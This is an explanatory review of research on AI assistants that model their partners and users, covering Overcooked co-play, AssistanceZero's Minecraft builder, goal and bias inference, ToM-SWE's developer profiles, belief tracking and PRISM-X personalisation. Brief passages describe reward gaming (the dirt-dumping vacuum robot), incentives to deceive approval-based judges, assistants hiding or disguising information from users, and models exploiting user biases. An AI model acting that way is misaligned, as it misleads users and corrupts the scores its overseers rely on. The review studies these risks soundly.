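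The researchers trained partners by self-play in computer-generated kitchens and, as in fictitious co-play, kept early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again in generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the game's next state, which meant anticipating its partner, because the partner's actions help determine that state. Agents trained without this prediction task did clearly worse in cross-play.

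Zhang and colleagues then tested the method with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each person was assigned to one kitchen and played a game with each of six agents:

| Training method | Main source of adaptation |
|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Partners with different seeds and skill levels |
| Maximum-entropy population | Partners with a bonus for variety |
| CoMeDi | Partners with conventions that work badly together |
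| PACE | An extra reward for identifying the partner |
| Cross-environment self-play | Many kitchens, no other partners |
| Cross-environment co-play | Many kitchens, many partners, next-state prediction |

Cross-environment co-play scored significantly higher than the other five agents. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. It had not trained in these kitchens, while the first four agents in the table had.

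The variety of kitchens and the prediction task seem the more likely explanations for the new method's lead. A greater variety of partners can't explain it, because CoMeDi's population averaged 0.43 on a measure of how differently the partners act in the same situation, while the new method's averaged 0.30.

Of the agents compared with the new one, PACE comes closest to having an explicit partner model, and it performed worse than the new agent. But the two differed in their training kitchens as well as in how they learned about partners, so the result doesn't show that identifying partners is a bad idea. A fairer test would add PACE's reward to the new method. The study with people also didn't include an agent trained with a cloned human, so it doesn't show whether human data would have improved the new agent further.

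Probes of the network suggest that it had learned something about people despite never practising with any. Its predictions of people's movements were better than chance, and more accurate for people who scored well with it. The researchers had also trained classifiers to recognise an artificial partner's skill, which they then applied to games with people. The people the classifiers labelled most skilled reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the relationship was loose. In the agent trained by self-play in many kitchens, the same kind of classifier couldn't detect the partner's skill.

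The agent also acted on this information. In all five standard kitchens, its choices in the same situation depended on its partner's skill. In one situation in Cramped Room, for instance, it was more likely to move out of the way of a weak partner. But all its training partners had learned to pursue the game's score, so it had no practice with partners who had other goals.

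## An assistant that infers a builder's goal in Minecraft

Most of the Overcooked agents did not have to infer their partners' goals, because both cooks earned the same points for the same soup. Someone who joins a stranger halfway through building a house has no such score, so they have to work out what the house should look like from what the builder does.

Researchers model this problem as an *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same score. The score measures progress towards the human's true goal, which only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which set out an early version, gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt. The robot does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, this would earn nothing because the floor would end up no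 cleaner.

Unlike the human, the assistant doesn't know the goal and can base its moves only on what it has seen so far. It therefore has to act on its best guess, watch for more evidence, or both.

### The building task

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier games. It takes place in a simplified Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions that each hold air or one of nine kinds of block. The builder sees the target house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the grid and the builder's moves, and the two can't talk.

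Placing a correct block or breaking a wrong one earns the pair 1 point, and a mistake loses 1 point. If the assistant thinks a block belongs somewhere with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. If we ignore later moves, the assistant should place the block only if p is above one half. Some jobs need little knowledge of the blueprint, such as digging out the foundation once the builder has outlined it, but decorations are much harder to guess.

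### Guessing the house and planning around the guess

A standard reinforcement learning method did badly here. In its first version the assistant built none of the house, and after careful tuning it built 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues think the score was too noisy to learn from, since it also depends on the builder's moves and even a sensible guess often loses a point. Most early moves are wrong, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. (The 7% version counted only the assistant's own moves. The researchers warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the builder from doing work it could do itself.)

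AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing a move. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go through self-play and search. AlphaZero's search needs to know what position and score each move leads to. The assistant knows neither, because the next position depends on the builder and the score depends on the hidden blueprint. A neural network with memory therefore fills the gaps. It has four outputs, called *heads*:

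- The policy head suggests promising moves.
- The value head estimates the points still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts the builder's next move.

To choose a move, the assistant simulates many continuations of the game. In each one, it repeats these steps:

1. It picks a move for itself that looks good or that it has seldom tried.
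2. It draws a move for the builder from the human-action head.
3. It works out the new grid and averages the score over the goal head's probabilities.
4. When it reaches a position it hasn't simulated before, it uses the value head's estimate for the rest of the game.

The goal head gives separate probabilities for each position, much as the Bayesian action decoder does for each hidden card. A move changes only one position, so separate probabilities are enough to score it.

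During training, the assistant plays with a simulated builder. The program then adjusts the assistant's predictions towards the real blueprint and the builder's real moves, and its policy head towards the moves that the search preferred. In tests on new houses, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated builder's moves from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search switched off, so the policy head had learned what it needed from the search during training. Without memory, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero.

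### Choosing a simulated builder

AssistanceZero learns a best response to whichever builder it practises with, so the choice of builder matters. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They then compared eight simulated builders. Two had learned to build as efficiently as possible, three were clones of the recorded players, and three combined a clone with search, as Hu, Wu and colleagues did in Hanabi. This table shows one of each kind:

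| Builder, working alone | Error in predicting people's moves | Finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The efficient builders were much too fast, and the assistants that practised with them did worst when paired with other builders. The clones predicted individual moves best, but their small errors added up over a session. The clone with search built at roughly a human pace, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

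### Results with simulated and real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. The *pretrained* assistant uses a network that learned from 10,000 games played by a cloned builder to predict the builder's moves without seeing the blueprint. Like an autocomplete tool, it acts only when it is confident about the builder's next move. The second assistant started from that network and learned to copy the experienced helper in the recordings, much as a language model learns to imitate answers written by people in *supervised fine-tuning*.

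| Assistant | House completed | Simulated builder's moves | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Then 16 people each built one house five times. The first build was for practice, and they did the other four alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. No one knew which assistant they had, and the expert couldn't see the blueprint either. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, people gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the builder broke a block or two, it broke the rest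 of the extra blocks itself.

The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with its simulated builder for as long as the researchers liked. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work with thousands of good examples, though these would be expensive to collect.

### Between a generic partner and a profile

AssistanceZero learns beforehand how people build and what houses tend to look like. During the session, it infers which house this person wants, and it can forget that goal afterwards. Its partner model therefore covers only the current goal and needs no user profile. A profile might improve its first guesses, for instance if someone always builds stone roofs. But a builder makes well over a hundred moves per house, which gives the assistant plenty of time to work out the goal without one.

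Unlike a blueprint, which stays the same throughout a session, a person's goals often change during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for 12 and later rules out dairy. The system updates a list of possible goals, written in plain language, as the conversation proceeds. A language model compares sets of goals two at a time and picks the one that fits the conversation better. The system acts on the sets picked most often and asks the user about the doubtful ones. In tests on shopping, household and coding tasks, it matched users' wishes better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly, though the users were mostly simulated.

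*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human's goal can change every round. It gives learning methods for both players that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The human has to change policy rarely, while the assistant adapts quickly. The guarantee also requires that goals don't change in response to earlier rounds, so it doesn't cover users whose wishes shift because of what the assistant did.

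A designer can also avoid inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only text that is highly predictable to a language model and to leave the real decisions to the programmer. This generic partner can't misread the programmer's goal because it never tries to infer it, but it also can't help with the less predictable parts.

### When a habit looks like a goal

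To infer a goal from someone's actions, an assistant has to assume something about how people pursue their goals. A builder who makes a wall four blocks high may want four blocks, or may want three and have miscounted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour fits any goal, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because one of the simplest is that people want exactly what they do and so never make mistakes.

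Laidlaw and colleagues gave their builders the blueprints, so they knew what each person was trying to build and could learn how real people's actions, including their mistakes, related to their goals. Outside an experiment, the assistant's designers rarely have that information.

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that infers a user's goals and biases together. It suggests stops for a day trip, and the user accepts or rejects them. About half of the simulated users refuse to consider any stop more than 500 metres from their current route, even if they would enjoy it.

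A made-up example shows how this habit could mislead an assistant. Suppose half of all users like museums, and half have the habit, independently of their tastes. Among users without the habit, those who like museums accept a suggested museum with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.2. The assistant suggests a museum 800 metres away, and the user says no.

| Assistant | Probability that the user likes museums, after the refusal | After the user accepts a museum 200 metres away |
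|---|---|---|
| Assumes nobody has the habit | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Allows for the habit | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The first assistant takes the habit for a dislike of museums. It may never suggest the nearby museum that would have corrected the mistake.

In De Peuter and Kaski's simulations, the assistant that inferred the habit led to significantly better trips after 11 interactions than versions that assumed either everyone or no one had it. But the researchers had told it which habit to look for, and real people have habits that no designer has listed. The researchers also warn that an accurate model of someone's biases could help an assistant exploit them.

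A partner model can be useful even when the assistant already knows the goal. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a user who can turn left for a safe 0.5 points or right towards a second choice. There, one option wins 1 point and the other loses 1. The user alone goes left. The best plan for an expert is to go right and then pick the winning option, so an assistant might suggest that. If the user follows each suggestion with probability α, and otherwise goes left at first and picks at random later, the average score is

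*(1 − α)/2 + α²*

At α = 0.3 this is 0.44, which is worse than no help. Good advice beats no advice only when α is above one half. While helping, Dieckow and Murena's assistant therefore estimates how often the user accepts suggestions and what they do otherwise. With simulated users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did about as well as an assistant that had this information from the start. Overestimating how often users would accept suggestions did the most harm.

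### A person who can't correct the robot

A wrong assumption about how people act can also leave the user with no way to correct the assistant. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot finish a four-block shape. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one before the robot adds the last. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

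The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. When building alone, someone who wants the wide shape always starts at the side, and someone who wants the tall one does so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is w, a block at the side raises it to 2w/(1 + w). Starting from 0.25, it reaches only 0.4, so the tall shape is still more likely and the robot puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side. The result is the tall shape either way whenever w is below one third.

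Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, so the robot takes a first block at the side to mean that the person wants the wide shape. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. The researchers prove that this is the best joint strategy in games where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling.

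But this works only if people use the code. When w is 0.25, the first robot builds the right shape 75% of the time. The second is always right with people who use the code, but only 62.5% of the time with people who build as if alone, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. Overall, the second is right more often than the first if more than a third of people use the code. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the second is the better design even if its assumptions are wrong, since it responds more to what people do, but they haven't tested it with people. The problem is less severe in Minecraft, because a builder can break a wrong block and AssistanceZero learns from the correction.

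### The incentive to deceive

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training an assistant on user approval gives it an incentive to deceive, because it is rewarded whenever it fools someone into a good rating. They argue that assistance games remove this incentive by rewarding the assistant only if the person gets what they wanted.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant does best by revealing its own failures. The assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If the assistant leaves the error log off, the user can't tell whether the installation worked. Running the experiment would average −0.5 points, so the user does nothing and scores 0. If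 the assistant turns the log on, the user runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5 points.

The argument depends on the score measuring the true goal. In Minecraft, a program compares the house with the blueprint, and the assistant can't influence that comparison. It also can't send messages, so the experiment didn't test for deception. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a written task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. A coding assistant could be scored with hidden tests. But an assistant that can fool the judge again has an incentive to deceive, and the researchers say only that their approach would leave "less incentive" to do so.

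Even with a perfect score, an assistant may do best by hiding information. Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons:

- The assistant knows something it can't say. It knows which versions of a program are compatible with the user's other software, so it hides the others from the list.
- The assistant wants to learn a preference. The user has to choose between two similar computers, and the assistant makes one look like a different type to see which type the user prefers.
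- The user makes mistakes. A short summary that leaves out some facts leads to better choices than a long manual.

The first two reasons disappear if both sides can instantly and accurately tell each other everything they know. In practice, messages take time and people misunderstand them. The third reason can remain even when neither side has private information.

Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it and still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. Few users know an assistant's policy that well. If the assistant disguises one of the computers, a user who doesn't know about the trick will believe something false.

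## A coding agent that keeps a model of each developer

AssistanceZero can discard what it learned about a builder after each house because the next house has a new blueprint. Programmers carry their projects and habits from one session to the next, so a coding agent might gain more from keeping a record of them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) finds little sign of this and argues that developers test coding agents on isolated tasks, which doesn't reward the agents for learning about their users. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, lists five that learn nothing from one task to the next. Four are mainly for running benchmarks, but the fifth, OpenHands, is also popular for everyday programming.

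*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added a memory of the developer to OpenHands. "ToM" stands for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends, and "SWE" for software engineering. The system writes a plain-text user profile that the developer can open and read.

### Two agents and three tiers of memory

The coding agent reads files, edits code and runs tests, as it did before. A second agent, also a language model, keeps the memory of the developer and gives advice. The memory has three tiers:

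- The raw sessions are complete records of past conversations.
- The session analyses describe what the developer wanted in each session, how they dealt with the agent and which coding preferences they showed.
- The overall profile combines the patterns from all the sessions.

A sample profile describes a senior backend developer who prefers TypeScript, likes concise answers and wants the agent to ask its questions at the start. It lists two coding rules (always add type annotations, write tests first) and has a one-line summary of each past session.

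The coding agent decides when to consult the modelling agent. OpenHands' *Theory of Mind (TOM) Agent*, the documentation for the released version, gives "Help me with that bug" and "Make it better" as suitable occasions. Zhou and colleagues use the request "Make me a website". On its own, the coding agent starts writing a website that doesn't meet the developer's needs. With the modelling agent, the request goes through these steps:

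1. The coding agent sends the modelling agent a question, along with the session so far.
2. The modelling agent starts with the overall profile in view. It can search or read the other two tiers, and by default takes at most three actions before it answers.
3. The modelling agent returns its suggestions and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. The coding agent adds the suggestions to its context and builds the site accordingly.
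5. After the session, the modelling agent analyses the conversation and updates the profile.

This arrangement keeps long histories out of the coding agent's context, where they could distract it from the code. In the released version, the profile is a file on the developer's own computer, and OpenHands recommends occasionally looking at the folder that holds it to see what the system has learned. Inspecting the generative model from Overcooked in this way wouldn't help, because it represents a player as 16 numbers that people can't interpret.

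### What the benchmarks reward

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on two variants of SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that check whether a fix works. The *ambiguous* variant gives the agent a vague version of the issue. GPT-5 plays a user who has the full version and can answer questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as both agents, the two-agent system solved 63.4% of the issues, compared with 51.9% for the coding agent alone.

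This benchmark has no user histories, so the 11.5-point gain can't come from knowledge of the individual user. It probably comes from using a second model to interpret the request, which would help with any user.

The *stateful* variant adds the histories, so the agent can look through 20 past sessions with the same user. The researchers collected 453 sessions from consenting developers and derived 15 profiles from them. Each profile combines an interaction style and a set of coding preferences. One simulated user, for example, answers in under 15 words, usually responds only to the first of several questions, and ignores questions once work has begun.

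Here the two-agent system solved 59.7% of the issues and the coding agent alone solved 18.1%. (These figures come from the abstract and results of the February 2026 version, and the abstract of *TOM-SWE* on the ICML conference site has them too. The introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%, which may be left over from an earlier draft. The gap is more than 40 points either way.)

The coding agent did much worse here than on the ambiguous variant. The tests are still the original ones, which check whether the code works, not whether the developer likes the commit messages. Most of the extra difficulty therefore seems to come from users who are harder to get answers from. An agent that knows it will get one short answer can put its most important question first.

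This is useful knowledge about a partner, but the benchmark makes it unusually easy to acquire. GPT-5 rewrote the messages in the histories to fit each profile, and the same profile then controlled the simulated user, so the histories already showed part of how that user would behave. Real developers are less consistent, and many would answer a second question if it helped get their bug fixed. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) tests preferences more directly by turning them into pass-or-fail coding requirements for the agent's work.

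### Summaries against raw history

The coding agent working alone had no help in using the histories, so a fairer rival is an agent that searches the past sessions itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the coding model, this search lowered the share of solved issues from 18.7% to 14.4%. The simulated users also rated each agent from 1 to 5:

| Coding model | Coding agent alone | With search of past sessions | With modelling agent |
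|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.26 | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3 | 2.48 | 2.54 | 3.24 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to turn old conversations into concrete constraints, not just retrieve them. The middle row is the best evidence for this. In the other two rows, the modelling agent still ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so the coding model also got help from a different and possibly stronger model.

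Using separate agents for coding and user modelling also seems to matter. In a preliminary run on 100 issues, a single agent that did both solved only about 27%. The modelling agent doesn't have to be large. With GPT-5 nano doing the modelling, the system solved 38% of 100 sampled issues. The modelling cost about 2 cents per session, compared with 17 cents for Claude Sonnet 4, on top of about $1.08 for the coding.

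*MemDev-Bench* (2026) reports a contrasting result. It tests memory systems on the histories of real code repositories, and agents given the raw records needed far fewer steps than agents with a memory system. The summaries tended to leave out how earlier work was done. Memory also made agents fail at tasks they could otherwise solve, mostly because they reused it without checking that it still applied. Both findings can be right, since these memories are about code, not people. A summary may preserve a developer's preferences for commit messages but lose the exact steps that fixed a similar bug.

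The ratings come from simulated users, which the researchers acknowledge can be too knowledgeable and too compliant. The researchers checked 30 ratings by hand and found good agreement (a correlation of 0.86). With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate of high ratings despite a failed fix was 21.5% for the two-agent system and 8.8% for the coding agent alone. Zhou and colleagues read 44 such cases and found that the users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication and had not been misled about the outcome, though a real developer whose build was still broken might give a lower rating.

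### Three weeks with professional developers

Seventeen professional developers then used the system for three weeks on their own work. Over 209 sessions, the modelling agent made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 86.2% of them, 74.1% as they were and 12.1% after changes.

The researchers examined 50 suggestions in detail. The successful ones usually had confidence scores of 90% to 95%, while the failures often had lower scores, such as 70%. An agent could use these scores to withhold suggestions when its confidence is low. Success also dropped sharply when the request gave almost no context, so the system seems to work best with requests that are only moderately vague.

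The study had no control group, and Zhou and colleagues make no claim about productivity. Developers judged each suggestion before the coding agent acted on it, so the 86% measures whether the advice sounded right, not whether it improved the code. Some of the advice, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits minimal, would have sounded right to almost anyone. To find out how much the personal history contributed, a study would have to offer some developers advice based on another developer's history.

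### The same test with another developer's profile

Huang, Du and Lan (2026) ran this comparison in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, though with simulated developers. They took 206 real coding sessions by 13 developers and used about 80% of each person's sessions to write a page of guidance on how that person likes to work. They then replayed the remaining sessions with a language model playing the developer, based on a summary of what the real developer had asked for. Another model graded the work out of 100.

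| Guidance for the coding agent | Average score | Replays in which the developer had to follow up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.64 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's, chosen at random | 67.75 | 27.6% |
| One page drawn from all the developers | 68.38 | 30.0% |

Only the pooled page was significantly better than no guidance. The developer's own page did not differ significantly from the pooled page or from another developer's page. Leaving a developer's own sessions out of the pool made no difference (68.37). None of the three kinds of guidance reduced the number of follow-ups.

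Two annotators compared the statements in the personal pages with the sessions and found at least weak support for about 87% of them. But a profile can be mostly accurate and still be of little use if it leads the agent to do what it should have done for every developer.

When a developer had at least six past sessions related to the new task, personal guidance beat the pooled page by 5.67 points and another developer's page by 8.92. With fewer related sessions, the pooled page was better. This pattern makes sense, but it rests on 12 tasks from one random split of the data. Some of the advantage may also come from knowing the project, even though Huang and colleagues told the model that wrote the pages to leave out details of particular tasks.

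The study is the closest thing to the missing control group, and it suggests that much of the 86% would remain if the agent used a different profile. It doesn't refute ToM-SWE, though, because its agent got one fixed page at the start and couldn't look anything up. Its sessions also began with developers' real requests, which may have left less to guess than issues that researchers had deliberately made vague.

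### Keeping track of what a user believes

Despite its name, ToM-SWE mostly stores goals and preferences. Its sample files have fields for the developer's intent, style and coding rules, but none for the developer's beliefs about the code. This matters when the developer is mistaken. Suppose a developer reads in a settings file that requests time out after 30 seconds. While the developer is at lunch, a colleague changes the limit to 5 seconds. The developer later asks why the server keeps dropping slow requests.

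| Event | True limit | What the developer sees | Limit the developer believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reads the file | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| The colleague changes it | 5 seconds | nothing | 30 seconds |
| Requests fail | 5 seconds | failures | 30 seconds |

The agent needs to notice that the developer hasn't seen the change and start its answer by telling them about it. A profile of the developer's preferences doesn't help with this.

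Psychologists test this ability with stories in which someone misses an event and is left with a false belief. A language model reads the whole story, so it can easily answer from what is true instead of from what the character knows. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, prevent this by making the model fill in something like the table above before it answers. At each step, the method computes

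*new belief = update(old belief, what the person has just observed)*

*action = choice(goal, new belief)*

The true state of the world affects a person's beliefs only through what that person observes. If nobody tells the developer about the change, the old belief stays. A message from the colleague updates only the beliefs of those who receive it. The method can also track what one person thinks another believes. It then rejects any answer that would require the person to know something they couldn't have found out.

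| Method | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| Asking a model directly (eight models) | 45.9% to 78.4% |
| Fixed rules without a language model | 75.6% |
| The full method (models from several companies) | 92.3% to 95.9% |

The method nearly eliminates the accuracy gap between weak and strong models. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.6% to 95.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B from 45.9% to 95.0%. Accuracy fell when models could freely overrule the completed table, because many of the conclusions they rejected were correct.

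The middle row is a reason for caution, however, because the rules alone scored 100% on one test, ToMi, without any language model. They scored only 6.75% on another, BigToM. The researchers had refined these rules using the test questions, but not the answers. Qian and colleagues point out that such tests may overstate how well a model understands other minds.

The stories also make it easy to tell who saw what, because they give plenty of evidence about who was in the room. A coding agent can see when a file changed, but it often can't tell whether the developer has read it since. It would have to estimate the probability or ask the developer.

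### A teacher that can see the user's state

Designers can try to train the skill into the model instead of adding a procedure at the time of use. This is difficult because chat logs don't record what users were thinking. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with simulated users whose mental state is available as data.

Before each message, the simulator updates a record of the user's goals, concerns, mood and trust in the assistant. One model writes the user's message from this record. A second model, the teacher, sees the same record and writes a well-informed reply. The student then learns to produce the teacher's reply from the conversation alone. The researchers trained three small models on 8,244 examples, some of them dialogues and others questions and answers about the simulated users. These are the changes in percentage points:

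| Model | Following a user's preferences in a reply (PrefEval) | Inferring a character's belief (BigToM) | Predicting the character's action (BigToM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +33.4 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +40.9 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +26.6 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

All three models became much better at respecting preferences, but OLMo became worse at reasoning about beliefs in BigToM. Llama also improved unevenly on the two skills, depending on its training data. Training on the dialogues alone raised its preference score from 24.5% to 66.0%, but its average on the belief and action tests only from 40.5% to 46.3%. Training on the questions and answers alone raised that average to 52.3% but lowered the preference score to 22.7%. An assistant that adapts well to a user's preferences may therefore still lose track of what the user knows.

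The results may not carry over to stronger models. Without this training, GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% on the preference test and 93.5% on the belief test, far above the best of the trained models.

There is also a limit to what a student can learn from a teacher with better information. When several mental states fit the same conversation, the student learns the average of the teacher's replies:

*probability of a reply, given the conversation = average, over the states that fit the conversation, of the teacher's probability of that reply*

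Suppose 70% of the simulated users who report a failing test want a quick fix, and 30% want to understand the bug. The teacher can tell them apart and gives each what they want, but the student can't, so it learns to offer a fix 70% of the time and an explanation 30% of the time. Asking the user would often work better, but the teacher already has the answer, so it is unlikely to demonstrate such a question. Wang and colleagues list drawing out real users' intentions as future work.

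### When the prompt describes somebody else

A model may also correctly infer who its user is and not act on it. A chatbot's *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's first message, sometimes describes the user. A small exploratory experiment gave models descriptions that didn't match the user. In one scenario, the prompt set up a friendly helper for young children, but the user wrote about investments, risk tolerance and a wife's maternity leave. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the user was an adult with adult concerns, but it still explained finance in children's terms.

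The same model did adjust to the user in some scenarios, mainly when the prompt was wrong about the user's expertise. It was less flexible about age or command of English. A model can adapt to an expert just by answering their questions, because the answers require expert material, but answering a question about pensions doesn't require addressing the user as an adult. When the prompt didn't describe the user, the model could recognise a likely child from the conversation.

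DeepSeek averaged 6 out of 9 for adaptation over seven scenarios, and the older Llama 3.3 70B averaged 5 over sixteen. Telling Llama to adapt to the user's needs and level didn't help; its average was 4.25. These numbers are very rough because each scenario ran only once per condition, and the language models judging the responses sometimes gave credit for simply doing what the user had asked. A model's written reasoning also may not show what determined its answer.

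Keeping to the children's style can be right, since the operator of a children's app may want simple language no matter who is typing. But "the user is a child" can be either a claim about the user, which evidence should be able to overturn, or part of an instruction, which evidence shouldn't overturn. A stored profile placed in the prompt creates the same ambiguity. Huang and colleagues address part of the problem by giving the developer's current request priority over the stored guidance. That protects developers who say what they want, but not those who don't realise that the profile describes them wrongly.

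## PRISM-X: personal and pooled fine-tuning compared by users

Huang and colleagues compared personal and pooled pages of advice for a coding agent, but language models played the developers and graded the work. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real people to make a similar comparison for chatbots. They tuned one model on a whole population's ratings and another on the same ratings with a small partner model for each rater, then asked the raters which they preferred.

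### The people and the four models

The ratings come from PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, rated up to four models' answers, and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. They also gave details about themselves and described how they wanted an AI to behave.

In September 2025, 530 of them came back. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, though nearly half lived in the UK or the US. Each person talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

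- The *unmodified* model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model with 8 billion parameters.
- The *prompted* model received a description of the participant in its instructions. Some descriptions gave only details such as age, gender and job. Others added the participant's own statement from 2023 and a summary of their past choices. Some participants got the 8-billion-parameter model and others a 70-billion-parameter one.
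- The *pooled* model was the 8-billion-parameter model after tuning on everyone's ratings.
- The *personal* model learned from the same ratings, but with a separate vector for each participant.

Participants had four conversations: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they picked the best first answer and chatted for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. All four models had instructions to keep their answers to about 50 words.

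### Ten numbers for each person

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. The personal model puts ten extra lists, together called the user's vector, in front of each conversation, as if the conversation began with ten invented words.

Learning them from scratch for each person would take far more ratings than PRISM has. The users therefore share a bank of ten components, each of which is a full set of ten lists, and a person's vector is a weighted sum of them:

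*vector of user i = wᵢ₁ × component 1 + wᵢ₂ × component 2 + … + wᵢ₁₀ × component 10*

Training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together, but only the ten weights belong to one person. If one component happened to make answers shorter and another made them warmer, someone who liked brisk replies would end up with a high weight on the first and a low weight on the second. (Real components needn't have such tidy meanings.)

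The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same message, where the user preferred answer A to answer B. For a vector v, let

*m(v) = log [P(A | v) / P₀(A)] − log [P(B | v) / P₀(B)]*

P is the tuned model's probability of writing an answer, and P₀ is the unmodified model's. The margin m is positive if tuning has made A more likely relative to B. Training minimises

*loss = α × [−log σ(β × m(user's vector))] + (1 − α) × [−log σ(β × m(generic vector))]*

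The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the tuned model may move from the original. Kirk and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5. With α at 0.5, each rating counts equally as the named user's and as an anonymous user's.

Suppose most people prefer the longer of two answers, but Vera prefers the shorter one. Other people's ratings pull the generic vector towards long answers, while Vera's weights can shift towards short ones. Suppose also that tuning multiplies the short answer's probability relative to the long one's by four with her vector, and divides it by four with the generic vector. The two parts of the loss for her rating are then 0.41 and 1.10, which average 0.75. With only the generic vector, the loss would stay at 1.10.

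A user who isn't in the training data gets the generic vector, which represents what the raters have in common. The same model can therefore act as a generic partner for new users and a personal one for users it has data on. The pooled model has no such vectors and trains on the ordinary single-term loss.

### What people preferred

The last four columns compare each model with the unmodified one.

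| Model | Picked after the first answer | Odds of being picked | Odds of being ranked best | Rating (0–100) | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | × 1.46 | × 1.70 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | × 1.31 | × 1.60 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | × 0.80 | × 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the other two. The pooled model, which had no information about who was typing, achieved about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The personal model led it by 1.46 points out of 100 in ratings and by 10 cents a week in a hypothetical purchase. The difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in rankings was not (p = 0.31). The differences in first picks and price narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

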